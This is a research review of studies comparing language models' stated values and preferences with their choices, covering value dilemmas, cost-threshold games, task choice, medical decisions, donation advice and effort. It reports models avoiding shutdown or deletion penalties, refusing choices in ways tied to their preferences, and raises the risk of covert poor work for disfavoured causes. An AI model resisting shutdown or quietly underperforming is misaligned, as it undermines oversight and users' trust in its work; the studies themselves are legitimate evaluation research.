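Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, created LitmusValues, a framework for ranking 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness, care and creativity. They took the values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To measure stated preferences, they asked models to choose between two values, for example by asking which was more important to uphold. They presented every pair in both orders and in five wordings, for a total of 1,200 forced-choice questions.

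The test of revealed preferences used 3,000 dilemmas written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, an AI that monitors other systems discovers that a scientist AI has overstated how well an experimental drug works. Reporting this supports truthfulness, while helping to hide it supports collaboration and the protection of sick children who need the drug. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labelled the values behind each action. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other action. Elo ratings, best known from chess, turned these wins and losses into a ranking of the values.

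The stated and revealed rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their statements and first in the dilemmas. With only 16 values, these correlations could arise by chance even if the rankings were unrelated, so they don't show that the models tend to do the opposite of what they say. The labels are also an uncertain guide to which value drove a choice. A model might report the drug results out of concern for future patients, and the choice would still count as a win for truthfulness.

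In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan and colleagues applied this framework to 24 models and allowed two further answers, "equal preference" and "depends". When these were available for the abstract values, models gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "depends", while Gemma-3-4B chose "equal preference" about 70% of the time. Variants of Mistral-3-8B also gave neutral answers on nearly all the dilemmas.

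Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers before ranking the values and compared three versions of the test:

- **Forced choice in both measurements.** The correlation between stated and revealed rankings varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B.
- **Neutral answers allowed in the statements only.** Correlations rose markedly, to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B.
- **Neutral answers allowed in both.** Correlations fell to near zero or below for many models, even after the researchers excluded those that were neutral more than 99% of the time.

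The version of the test also changed which models looked most consistent. When only the statements could be neutral, more capable models had higher correlations between their two rankings (ρ = 0.58 across 16 models). The other two versions showed no such relation.

### Strong preferences or easy cases

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that allowing neutral statements isolates strong preferences. If a model has no settled priority between care and freedom, forcing it to choose adds noise to its ranking, and letting it answer "depends" removes that noise. The main objection is that dropping the neutral answers may leave only the easy cases. For example, Chiu and colleagues found that the leading models they tested all ranked privacy first or second and usually put creativity near the bottom. A model that answers decisively only on pairs like privacy and creativity will look consistent but reveal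 little about itself.

The objection is only partly right about this experiment. The dilemmas were still forced choices when the correlation rose, and it still covered all 16 values. No hard dilemma was dropped from the revealed ranking, so the rise must have come from the statements.

But the statements that remain may be too few to support a full ranking. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 questions. If a model is neutral 90% of the time, that leaves an average of 15 decisive answers per value, and they may not be spread evenly. For example, care could win all its remaining comparisons because they are only against creativity and adaptability. The experiment also lacks a generic control like Blandfort and Pawar's, so we don't know whether another model's statements would have predicted the choices equally well.

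The wording of the prompts may have changed along with the answer options. The prompts that allow neutral answers always describe the two values as conflicting or posing a dilemma, whereas Chiu and colleagues' prompts don't mention any conflict. If the forced-choice version used the original wording, the new wording could account for some of the rise.

Correlations between stated and revealed preferences scatter around zero when both measurements allow neutral answers, which also complicates the interpretation. If a neutral answer always marked a weak preference, dropping neutral answers from the dilemmas should have made the revealed ranking clearer. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that too few decisive choices remained to give a stable ranking. That could well explain the result, but it also means that dropping neutral answers only works when enough decisive choices remain.

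Tests of social bias suggest that neutral options don't simply remove weak preferences. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), models could decline to choose between social groups. When they did choose, their preferences closely matched those they showed when they had to choose. If the neutral option had mainly removed weak preferences, the remaining answers should have been more one-sided.

Two further analyses could help settle the question. The first would keep the original forced-choice statements only for pairs where the model still states a preference when allowed to be neutral. If weak preferences caused the low correlation, the correlation should rise, whereas dropping the same number of pairs at random should not raise it. The second would examine dilemmas between values the model called equal. If the model favours each value about half the time, its statement was accurate, but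 if it favours one 90% of the time, dropping the pair hid a disagreement between its statement and its choices.

### Agreement and coverage

Results can depend heavily on how neutral answers are treated. In an invented example, a researcher measures stated and revealed preferences on 100 pairs of options and allows neutral answers in both.

| | Chose A | Chose B | Neutral choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
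| Stated A | 14 | 1 | 10 | 25 |
| Stated B | 2 | 13 | 10 | 25 |
| Neutral statement | 14 | 16 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

Both answers pick an option on 30 of the 100 pairs, and they match on 27 of those. If the researcher drops every pair with a neutral answer, agreement is 90%. If neutral counts as a third category, the 20 pairs with two neutral answers also match, and agreement is 47%. Unrelated answers with the same totals would match on 35% of pairs (0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.40), so kappa is 0.12/0.65, or about 0.18. If every neutral answer counts as a failure, agreement is 27%.

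All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 90% shows that the model rarely contradicts itself when it states a preference and also makes a choice. Someone who wants to predict its behaviour also needs to know how often it does both. Of its 50 stated preferences, the model acted on 27, contradicted 3 and made no choice on the other 20.

Researchers should therefore report coverage, the share of pairs with two decisive answers, alongside agreement. Coverage here is 30%. The scoring rule they fix in advance should say how neutral answers are treated and set a minimum coverage.

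It also helps to score the direction of a preference separately from whether the model expresses one. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) does this for people who compare two recordings and may answer "no preference". In the example above, the stated and chosen directions agree closely. But the model makes a neutral choice 40% of the time whether or not it stated a preference, so a neutral statement doesn't predict a neutral choice.

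Another approach is to calculate how far the missing answers could change the result. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* scores each refusal at whichever end of the scale most weakens its finding, and some of its results still hold. In the example, agreement would be 27% if forced answers on the 70 remaining pairs all mismatched and 97% if they all matched. The 90% is therefore weak evidence of what agreement would be if every pair were answered.

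### What happens as the cost rises

A single choice doesn't show how strong a preference is, but a researcher can measure this by making one option gradually worse. The model may switch abruptly at some threshold, choose that option less and less often, keep choosing it regardless, or go back and forth.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested eight models from 2025 or earlier in a game. The model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The goal was to score as many points as possible. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or a chance of deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 earned free time. The researchers varied the size of the penalty or reward over 11 levels, from 0 to 10, and collected 50 answers at each level.

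| Pattern | Combinations of model and category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Switches at once | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided 3 once the chance of deletion reached 50% |
| Switches gradually | 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, restricted capabilities |
| Hardly changes | 21 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, all six categories |
| Changes erratically | 22 | GPT-4o, human oversight |

Mikaelson and colleagues count only the combinations with a sudden or gradual switch as coherent, which gives 5 out of 48, or 10.4%. Another 17 showed what they call a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none. Hung contrasts the 10.4% figure with the more coherent preferences found by another group.

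The 10.4% depends heavily on a strict rule. If the share of 3s rose even slightly between two levels after falling earlier, the pattern couldn't count as coherent. Suppose a model's true probability of choosing 3 falls steadily from 95% to 5%, nine points at a time. With 50 answers at each level, chance alone would produce at least one such reversal in about three experiments out of four. GPT-4o's choices in the deletion category ranged from always to never choosing 3, but the researchers classified its trade-off as weak because the choices changed irregularly across levels. By a looser standard, 23 of the 48 combinations showed a statistically significant relation between the level and the choice.

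Some of the coherent patterns may also come from following a simple rule rather than weighing one outcome against another. The figures for Claude Opus 4.1 imply that it chose 3 when the chance of deletion was zero and never when it was higher. A rule such as "avoid any risk of deletion" would produce this. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gradual switch is hard to interpret because the printed prompt about restricted capabilities defines both ends of the scale as lengths of shutdown.

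A model that never switches may care little about the penalty, or it may just be following the instruction to maximise its points. To test whether models avoid shutdown only to keep earning points, Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the game and called it the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour hardly changed, which counts against that explanation. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, but the repeat had only a fifth as many answers and the estimated effect was only slightly smaller.

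Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) show in *Incoherent Values?* how much the results of strict and lenient tests can differ. They wrote 100 series of seven statements in which one desirable or undesirable feature changed step by step, and had models choose between each statement and 30 others. On average, only 59.5% of the resulting curves never moved in the wrong direction. Yet the closest curve without reversals accounted for about 93% of the variation, and 77.2% of the curves had a significant trend. The models clearly responded to the feature, but often not in a perfectly consistent order.

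A model can also score well on a strict test when its answers don't change at all, because a flat line never moves in the wrong direction. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the strict test (80.1%) but the smallest share of significant trends (58%), and its average curve was notably flat. Reporting a trend test alongside the strict one helps readers spot this problem.

### Comparing choice rates with the strength of a statement

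If a model rates one task far above another, it should choose it more reliably than when the ratings are close. A standard way to describe this is the logistic choice model, which *MixDPO* (2026) uses for preferences between texts. With *d* as the difference between two tasks' ratings, the probability of choosing the higher-rated task is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*)).

β describes how quickly choices become more reliable as the gap in ratings grows. If a model chooses the higher-rated task 73% of the time when the gap is 10 points, β is about 0.1. The formula then predicts 62% for a gap of 5 points and 88% for a gap of 20. The researcher can estimate β from half of the pairs and check the predictions on the rest. If the model chooses the higher-rated task 75% of the time whatever the gap, its ratings predict the direction of its choices but not their strength.

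This comparison needs repeated choices in both orders, at a temperature above 0. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of each choice, which changes β, so values of β measured at different temperatures aren't comparable.

When the choices involve a rising penalty, the model can state its limit in advance. In a separate conversation, a researcher might ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 what chance of deletion it would accept for one more point. An answer near 50% would match where it switched in the game, while "none at all" would not. A model that goes back and forth has no single switching point, so the researcher should compare its stated limit with how often it chose each option at every penalty level.

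## Evidence on preferences among tasks, entities and outcomes

Researchers have compared models' stated preferences with several kinds of behaviour, including picking a task, diagnosing a patient, advising a donor and writing an essay. Stated preferences predicted which task a model picked and what it advised, though more strongly in some models than in others. They mostly did not predict how well a model did its work.

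### Choosing between tasks

All five models that Nahum and colleagues tested tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher, but the strength of this relation varied widely. In the table, the gap is the average difference in rating between the chosen task and the other one. The slope is β from the logistic choice model in the previous section. The last column uses the slope to estimate how often a model would pick a task it had rated 10 points above the alternative, assuming the model favours neither position.

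| Model | Gap in rating | Slope (β) | Picks the task rated 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.2 | 0.127 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 0.111 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.9 | 0.042 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1 | 0.034 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 0.020 | 55% |

Every slope was significantly above zero, but for Llama and Mistral a 10-point lead predicted the choice only slightly better than chance. The gap in points is a poor way to compare models, because a model that spreads its ratings widely can have a large gap even if its ratings predict its choices less reliably. Gemini, for example, has the largest gap, but its slope is less than half of GPT-4o's.

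Noise in the ratings explains little of this, except perhaps for Llama. When the models rated each task a second time, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 on average. Llama's two ratings of a task differed by about 16 points on average, compared with about 5 for the other models.

Some of the agreement may reflect what the models can do rather than what they prefer. The list of 1,305 tasks included 169 that involve physical actions and 70 that a model should refuse for ethical or legal reasons. If those groups don't overlap, about a third of random pairs contain at least one such task. A model might give painting a fence a low rating, and then choose to summarise an article instead, only because it can't paint. The models' explanations for their lowest ratings often included words such as "physical", "illegal" and "unethical". However, ability doesn't explain every rating, since the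 models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter. Repeating the analysis on pairs where the model can and will do both tasks would show how much of the agreement remains.

The researchers also added a sentence to one of the two tasks to make it more or less attractive, and tested the same sentence on the ratings. GPT-4o's ratings and choices sometimes moved in opposite directions:

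| Sentence added | GPT-4o's average rating | Chose the task with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 51.1% |
| A $1,000 reward for success | 92.5 | 70.7% |
| A threat of punishment | 96.1 | 43.2% |
| The task is too hard and effort is pointless | 85.8 | 24.7% |

The promise of money raised both reported motivation and how often the task was chosen. But GPT-4o reported slightly more motivation for tasks the prompt called pointless, yet avoided them three times out of four when given a choice. Training may push a model to sound willing when it sees only one task, whereas a model that sees two can turn one down and still be helpful. If so, ratings of single tasks will miss some dislikes that choices reveal, and researchers looking for those dislikes should ask for comparisons.

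### Preferences about the model's own situation

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compares what models said they preferred with how they moved through a virtual environment and which conversation topics they selected. It also tests how costs and rewards changed the models' behaviour. Stated preferences and behaviour correlated reliably across conditions. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that preference satisfaction could in principle serve as a measure of welfare in some current AI systems, but they are uncertain whether their own methods measure welfare successfully.

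A habit such as picking option A is unlikely to produce the agreement, because moving through an environment is very different from giving a verbal report. Shared wording could still produce it if the environment's options were labelled with words from the verbal question.

A correlation between one kind of question and one kind of behaviour also leaves open whether a different question would have revealed the same preference. Hung tested this by asking eight models about the same 15 outcomes with five instruments. The outcomes included shutdown, loss of memory between conversations, human oversight, repetitive work and being able to leave a distressing conversation. The instruments were:

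- a forced choice between two outcomes;
- a prediction of which outcome the model would choose;
- a game in which the model collects points at a rising cost, described in numbers;
- the same kind of game with the cost described in words;
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another.

Each model answered every question five times. Hung then used generalisability theory, a statistical method from psychology that divides the variation in scores among the features of the measurement that produced it. If one model values free time more than another in the forced choice, and also gives up more points for it in the game, the difference is attributed to the combination of model and outcome, because it persists when the instrument changes. If the difference disappears or reverses in the game, it is attributed to the combination of model, instrument and outcome.

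| Source of variation | What it means | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Some outcomes score higher for every model on every instrument | 17.9% |
| Instrument and outcome | An instrument raises or lowers certain outcomes for every model | 29.7% |
| Model and outcome | A model differs from the others in the same way on every instrument | 2.7% |
| Model, instrument and outcome | A model differs from the others in a way that depends on the instrument | 18.6% |
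| Repetition | The same model answers the same question differently | 31.1% |

The main result is that 87.6% of the variance in how models differed depended on the instrument. This is calculated from the two rows that distinguish one model from another, with variances of 0.0279 for model and outcome and 0.1963 for model, instrument and outcome, as 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279). The percentage covers only the differences between models, not everything the instruments measured.

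Noise alone can make instruments seem to disagree, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which every instrument measured the same underlying preferences. The average share in these simulations was 27.8%, and only 5% of them exceeded 36.5%. The observed share, 87.6%, was far above that in any simulation. Unlike with an agreement floor, a result above this null floor is evidence that the instruments disagree.

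The same variances show how well a study would reproduce a model's preferences if someone repeated it with new instruments. With *k* instruments and *n* repetitions of each question, the generalisability coefficient is

*G* = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/*k* + 0.3279/(*kn*)).

The last number, 0.3279, is the variance between repetitions. *G*, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.05 for one instrument used once and 0.35 for the five instruments and five repetitions in this study. Doubling the repetitions would raise it only to 0.38, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80, a conventional standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments. Asking the same question hundreds of times therefore gives a precise answer to that question but little evidence of what a differently worded interview would find.

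The coefficient varied widely between outcomes. It was 0.89 for human oversight, 0.77 for criticism and 0.75 for the properties of a successor model, but zero for deleting the model's weights, keeping its memory, reducing its computing power and leaving a distressing conversation. A zero means that the instruments could not reliably distinguish the models from one another. The models may still have had a preference that they all shared, as in the earlier example of ten models that all love light verse.

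Agreement between measures depended heavily on how similar they were. Forced choices and predictions of those choices correlated at 0.99, and the two games correlated at 0.86. But forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with the game that used numbers and −0.29 with the game that used words. The 0.99 may overstate the models' self-knowledge, because the two questions used almost the same format and neither involved acting on the answer. The correlations also used preferences averaged over all eight models, so they can't show that any one model predicted its own choices better than another model could have.

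Low agreement between the choices and the games may also arise because the choices test which outcome a model considers better, whereas the games test how large a penalty must be before it stops collecting points. As in Mikaelson and colleagues' game, a model may keep collecting points just because the prompt told it to, so its answers can reveal little about which outcomes it prefers.

Hung also designed a behavioural instrument in which options carried costs or rewards but never ran it, so the results only compare questions with each other and can't show whether any of them predicts behaviour. The main analysis needed a complete set of scores, which excluded Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3. Claude gave usable answers to only 63.3% of the questions and refused 18.4%. The 87.6% figure therefore doesn't cover Claude, even though its developer has promised to record its models'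 preferences.

Refusals also depended on the instrument. When asked how much one outcome was worth in terms of another, models refused 8.6% of the time and gave usable answers 71.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% in the game described in words. Even usable answers could be uninformative. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stayed in the analysis, answered exactly zero to 96% of these exchange-rate questions. Those answers could have exaggerated the disagreement between instruments, but they don't explain it, because leaving out any one instrument still gave a share between 81.3% and 93.4%.

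### Stated and estimated costs in medical decisions

A model that recommends treatments or diagnoses has to weigh one kind of mistake against another. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could describe how they weigh these mistakes in four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each patient, the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

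The best decision depends on the probability *p* that the patient is ill and on three costs: *F* for a false alarm, *M* for a missed illness and *D* for deferring. The expected costs are

- (1 − *p*) × *F* for diagnosing the illness;
- *p* × *M* for ruling it out;
- *D* for deferring.

Suppose the probability of illness, *p*, is 0.3, and the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. The expected loss is then 0.7 for diagnosing the illness and 1.2 for ruling it out, so the model should defer. If the loss for deferring were 1 instead, the model should diagnose the illness. An observer who knows *p* and sees many decisions can infer the losses that best explain them. Only the ratios between losses matter, because doubling all three leaves every decision unchanged.

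The researchers asked each language model for the probability in one prompt and for a decision in another. They estimated the language model's costs from its decisions, using a three-option version of the logistic choice model. In separate prompts, they also asked the language model what costs it would use, in general and for a particular patient. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched those implied by each set of costs.

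| Model | Stated in general | Stated for the patient | Estimated from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The estimated costs had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues scored them on the same decisions they had used to estimate them. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, so a rule that always guessed "defer" might have scored nearly as well. A fairer test would score the estimates on held-back decisions and compare the result with that rule's score.

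The stated costs still predicted the models' decisions poorly. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, they matched fewer than a third of its decisions, which is worse than picking one of the three actions at random would do on average. All the models tended to say that a missed illness was worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Naming the patient made little consistent difference.

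The self-report and the decision came from separate prompts with different answer formats, but both concerned the same medical problem, so a difference in topic is unlikely to explain why they matched poorly. The self-report prompt asked how many times worse one error is than the other, which may simply be hard to answer. An experienced doctor might also make consistent decisions without being able to say whether a missed illness is four or ten times as bad as a false alarm. Researchers could test the model's self-knowledge without this difficulty by asking what it would do at several probabilities of illness and calculating the ratio from its answers.

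Estimated costs had some predictive value under a new prompt. Yamin and colleagues told the models to use particular costs and predicted from the estimated costs how much this would reduce the harm from the models' decisions. The predictions correlated with the actual reductions at 0.56. The fairest comparison would be to make the same predictions from the models' stated costs.

However, the estimated costs also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added a probability to the decision prompt, the models became more willing to decide, as if deferring had become more costly. No single self-reported cost could have matched the models' decisions both with and without the probability. Researchers who find a gap between what a model says and what it does therefore need to check how much its behaviour varies between prompts before concluding that the self-report is wrong.

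### Advice to a donor

Models' stated preferences very closely predicted their donation advice in an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*) took 72 entities that could receive donations and asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between two at a time. They presented all 2,556 pairs five times, balanced the order of the options, and turned the choices into Elo ratings. They then asked the models, in separate queries, which of two entities a user should donate to.

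Across the five models, the rankings from preferences and advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models instead divided $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. No model was told to act on its preferences.

The separate queries rule out an effect of reading an earlier answer. But the preference questions and the paired advice questions used the same entity names, the same choice between two options and the same scoring. Asking which charity a model prefers is also nearly the same as asking which one deserves a donation. The format seems to matter, because preferences and advice agreed slightly better when both came from paired choices than two measures of preference did in different formats. Those two measures, paired choices and a direct ranking of 36 entities, correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different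 numbers of entities.

The advice prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective. Slama and colleagues say this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. They added the line, and made the models begin their answers with a statement of compliance, because the models often refused to choose. A user who simply asks for advice may get a refusal, and the model's preference would then appear in how often it refuses.

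The researchers tested this by removing the statement of compliance and repeating each request up to 100 times until the model gave a usable answer. All five models refused more often when the choice involved entities they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Refusals were especially common when both entities ranked low.

Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing to choose between entities, depending on how preferred the entities were. They said the choice was a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals involving the most-preferred quarter of entities, but in 51% to 61% of those involving the least-preferred quarter. With less-preferred entities, they were more likely to say that they had to stay neutral.

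The refusals are stronger evidence of coupling than the advice, because refusing is very different from naming a favourite. They still don't show that preference caused the refusals, since controversy could both lower an entity's ranking and make a model cautious about recommending it. Comparing entities that people consider equally controversial would help separate the two explanations.

### Working for a preferred cause

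If a model prefers one charity to another, it might work harder when success benefits the one it prefers. Slama and colleagues tested this with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told the model that the user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named entity if the answers were correct. Apart from common settings, the preference measurement and this test shared only the entity's name.

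On the larger set of 9,427 questions, two of the five models were more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A third showed a weak relation in the opposite direction, which was significant on a second, smaller set of questions. The other two showed no relation. The researchers had decided in advance that a positive result in two models would count as weak evidence that the effect generalises.

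The correlations make the effect look larger than it was. In the model with the 0.64 correlation, accuracy ranged from 88.9% for the least-preferred entities to 89.5% for the most-preferred, or about 64 extra correct answers out of 9,427. Averaging over thousands of questions removed most of the noise, so this small difference produced a clear ranking. The difference could also arise because an unpopular or controversial name distracts the model from the passage.

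Refusal results on these questions were just as mixed. One model refused more often for entities it liked less, another for entities it liked more, and a third showed no significant relation between refusal and preference. The other two never refused.

The researchers then tried longer tasks that required tools, using 53 questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, and 16 computer security challenges from Cybench. They compared each model's performance for its five favourite entities with its performance for its five least favourite. None of the models performed significantly better for its favourites. If the models solved half the tasks, a simple comparison with five attempts per task and entity would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points on GAIA and 10 on Cybench. An effect as small as the one on BoolQ would almost certainly have been missed.

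Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a stronger test using work that can vary more in quality than a yes-or-no answer. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese into English. The researchers had already measured each model's preferences among outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, saving animals or adopting political policies. These preferences were very consistent. On average, a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of its held-out choices.

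The writing prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which of the two entries was better, without seeing the outcomes, and compared each pair in both orders. The researchers ran 8,400 comparisons and excluded ties from the percentages.

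They also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could produce better or worse work and that the judges would notice.

| Change to the prompt | Entries judged better after the change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less-preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An added instruction to try hard | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the model's role | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
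| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering a preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while an instruction to try hard improved it in 25. The confidence interval for preferred outcomes is consistent with a small average effect, but excludes one close to that of the instruction.

The length of the entries showed the same difference. Telling the models to try hard made their reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, while naming a preferred outcome added fewer than 2 words. The judges tended to favour longer entries, so some of the 76.8% may reflect length as well as quality.

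Zhou and Ackerman also tested several explanations for the lack of an effect. Larger differences in preference between outcomes didn't lead to larger differences in essay quality, as they should have if the original differences had been too small to matter. The effect also didn't appear when the models could reason before writing. The models were capable of better essays, since an instruction to try hard easily beat the basic prompt, but a preferred outcome brought no improvement over that prompt.

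The preference measurement and the writing task were in separate conversations, with different answer formats and scoring, but they shared a description of the outcome. If anything, this overlap should have helped the preference carry over to the writing, so it can't explain why the effect was missing. The main weakness is the narrow range of outcomes. In three of the four categories, even the less-preferred outcome saved lives. The researchers also didn't test the most capable models because of the cost.

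The result for harmful outcomes complicates the conclusion that preferences don't affect effort. Models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The models presumably disliked these outcomes, but the researchers chose them because developers train models to avoid them, and didn't measure how each model ranked them. The effect may come from a strong aversion, from a trained response to harmful requests that stops short of refusal, or from both. Measuring preferences for the harmful outcomes too would show whether quality falls gradually as outcomes get worse or only when they are harmful enough to trigger safety training.

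### Why advice and choices follow preferences but effort mostly doesn't

Part of the answer is probably that choosing and advising resemble stating a preference. If a model has learned from its training data that people admire one charity more than another, it can name that charity whether a user asks which it prefers or which deserves a donation. But for the model to work harder for that charity, the preference has to change how it reads a passage or writes an essay that has nothing to do with the charity.

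The results from Slama and colleagues fit this explanation. The relation with preferences was strongest for advice in the same format, weaker when the models divided a sum of money, and weaker still for refusals. It was inconsistent for accuracy. These measurements also differ in how noisy they are, so this order is only suggestive.

Another explanation is that the user's request determines how hard a model works. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful pushes them to perform well whoever benefits. However, Zhou and Ackerman found that models did better work than they did by default when the prompt asked for it. Models seem to respond to instructions about effort but not to ordinary differences in what their success will achieve. A choice between two tasks is different because the user has left it open, so even a slight preference can decide it.

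A researcher could test this by leaving the amount of effort open as well. A model might write a short appeal for each of several charities and decide how many of ten optional revisions to make to each appeal. If it makes more revisions for the charities it prefers, its preferences can affect effort when nobody has specified how much is enough. If it makes the same number for all of them, its preferences may affect only its answers to questions about which option is better.

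Preferences might also be learned associations that never become goals. In that case, a model would rank charities consistently without tending to promote the ones it ranks highest. Slama and colleagues point out that the implications for safety are different if helpfulness training is instead suppressing an existing tendency. A suppressed tendency could return in a model with less of that training, or in a situation where it isn't clear what being helpful requires. They propose testing models with different amounts of helpfulness training to help distinguish the two explanations.

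Nahum and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result on effort, but differences between tasks could explain it. Models did the tasks and rated their motivation in separate sessions. A model's motivation rating for a task correlated at 0.31 with GPT-4o's rating of the effort in the finished work and at 0.33 with the work's overall quality. These correlations are across different tasks, some of which a model can't do, such as counting to a billion or lifting a box. A model will probably report little motivation for such tasks and also produce a poor answer, which would create a correlation even if motivation had no effect on the work.

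A better test is to keep the task the same and change the motivation. Across the models, sentences meant to motivate consistently raised the motivation ratings but didn't consistently improve the work. The promise of $1,000 raised GPT-4o's average rating by 11 points, but its judged effort fell from 5.83 to 5.58 on a seven-point scale. A threat to take money away raised Gemini's rating by 21 points and its judged effort by only 0.13.

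Discouraging sentences had a more reliable effect. When the prompt described the task as meaningless, all five models put in less effort and wrote shorter answers. They may still have been responding to an instruction, because a model could reasonably take the sentence as a sign that a short answer will do. Telling a model to try hard has a similar effect in the opposite direction.

In both experiments, it was easier to make models do worse by describing a task or its result as bad than to make them do better by offering something they wanted. The more pressing risk may therefore be that a model does poor work, without saying so, for a cause it has learned to avoid. To detect this, an evaluator would have to give the model the same task for acceptable and objectionable causes and compare the finished work, since a list of the model's favourite outcomes wouldn't reveal it.

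## Evidence on personality traits and behavioural dispositions

Personality questionnaires cover general tendencies, such as caution or impulsiveness, rather than choices between two named options. To test a model's answers, researchers must therefore decide what a cautious or impulsive model would do in a particular situation. They have used laboratory games, open-ended requests and written dilemmas for this, and in most cases the models' self-reports predicted their behaviour poorly.

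### From a questionnaire item to a scenario

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, researchers at Google turned questionnaire items on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into requests for advice. The table shows one item at each step.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire item | Being future oriented |
| Statement for the model to rate | "I recommend that a person should be future oriented." |
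| Scenario | A user can put their savings into a pension or spend them on a year of travel while still young, and asks which to do |
| Action that fits the statement | Invest the money |
| Action that contradicts it | Take the year off |

Rewording the items as advice removed an ambiguity. If a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam, a model that "puts itself in another's shoes" could side with either the user or the friend.

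A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each of 155 statements. The researchers kept a scenario only if all three reviewers agreed that it posed a real dilemma and that one action fitted the statement while the other contradicted it. This removed 8% of the scenarios. As a check, the researchers paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, and the reviewers rejected 87% of these pairs.

To measure behaviour, the researchers presented each scenario 20 times and told the model to recommend one action in at most two sentences. Another language model matched each reply to an action without grading the reply's quality. The scenario never mentioned the self-report statement, so the two measures differed in wording as well as in answer format and scoring.

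The questionnaires treat putting the present before the future as a sign of impulsiveness, so recommending the year off counts as impulsive. But someone could spend a decade planning a year of travel, so a high impulsiveness score may partly reflect well-considered advice.

### Stable profiles and unpredictable behaviour

A model can describe itself consistently and still behave in ways that its description doesn't predict. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire to 18 models. Six were base models, trained only to continue text, and six were the same models after further training as assistants. The assistants described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models did, and their answers varied less between repeats on five of the six traits. Self-regulation rose with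 conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, roughly as it does in people.

The researchers then tested 12 assistant models on the four tasks that Kocielnik and colleagues later used: the card game, the implicit-bias test, the honesty questions and the moral dilemmas. The honesty questions gave two scores, one for how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy and one for whether that confidence stayed the same on review. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a score were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance.

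Self-reports could still be linked to behaviour when an association runs opposite to the expected direction. Chance alone would make about 5% of associations significant at the usual threshold, but 24% were significant, which suggests that some of them were real. An evaluator could use these associations, however, only if each one kept its direction in new runs of the same model.

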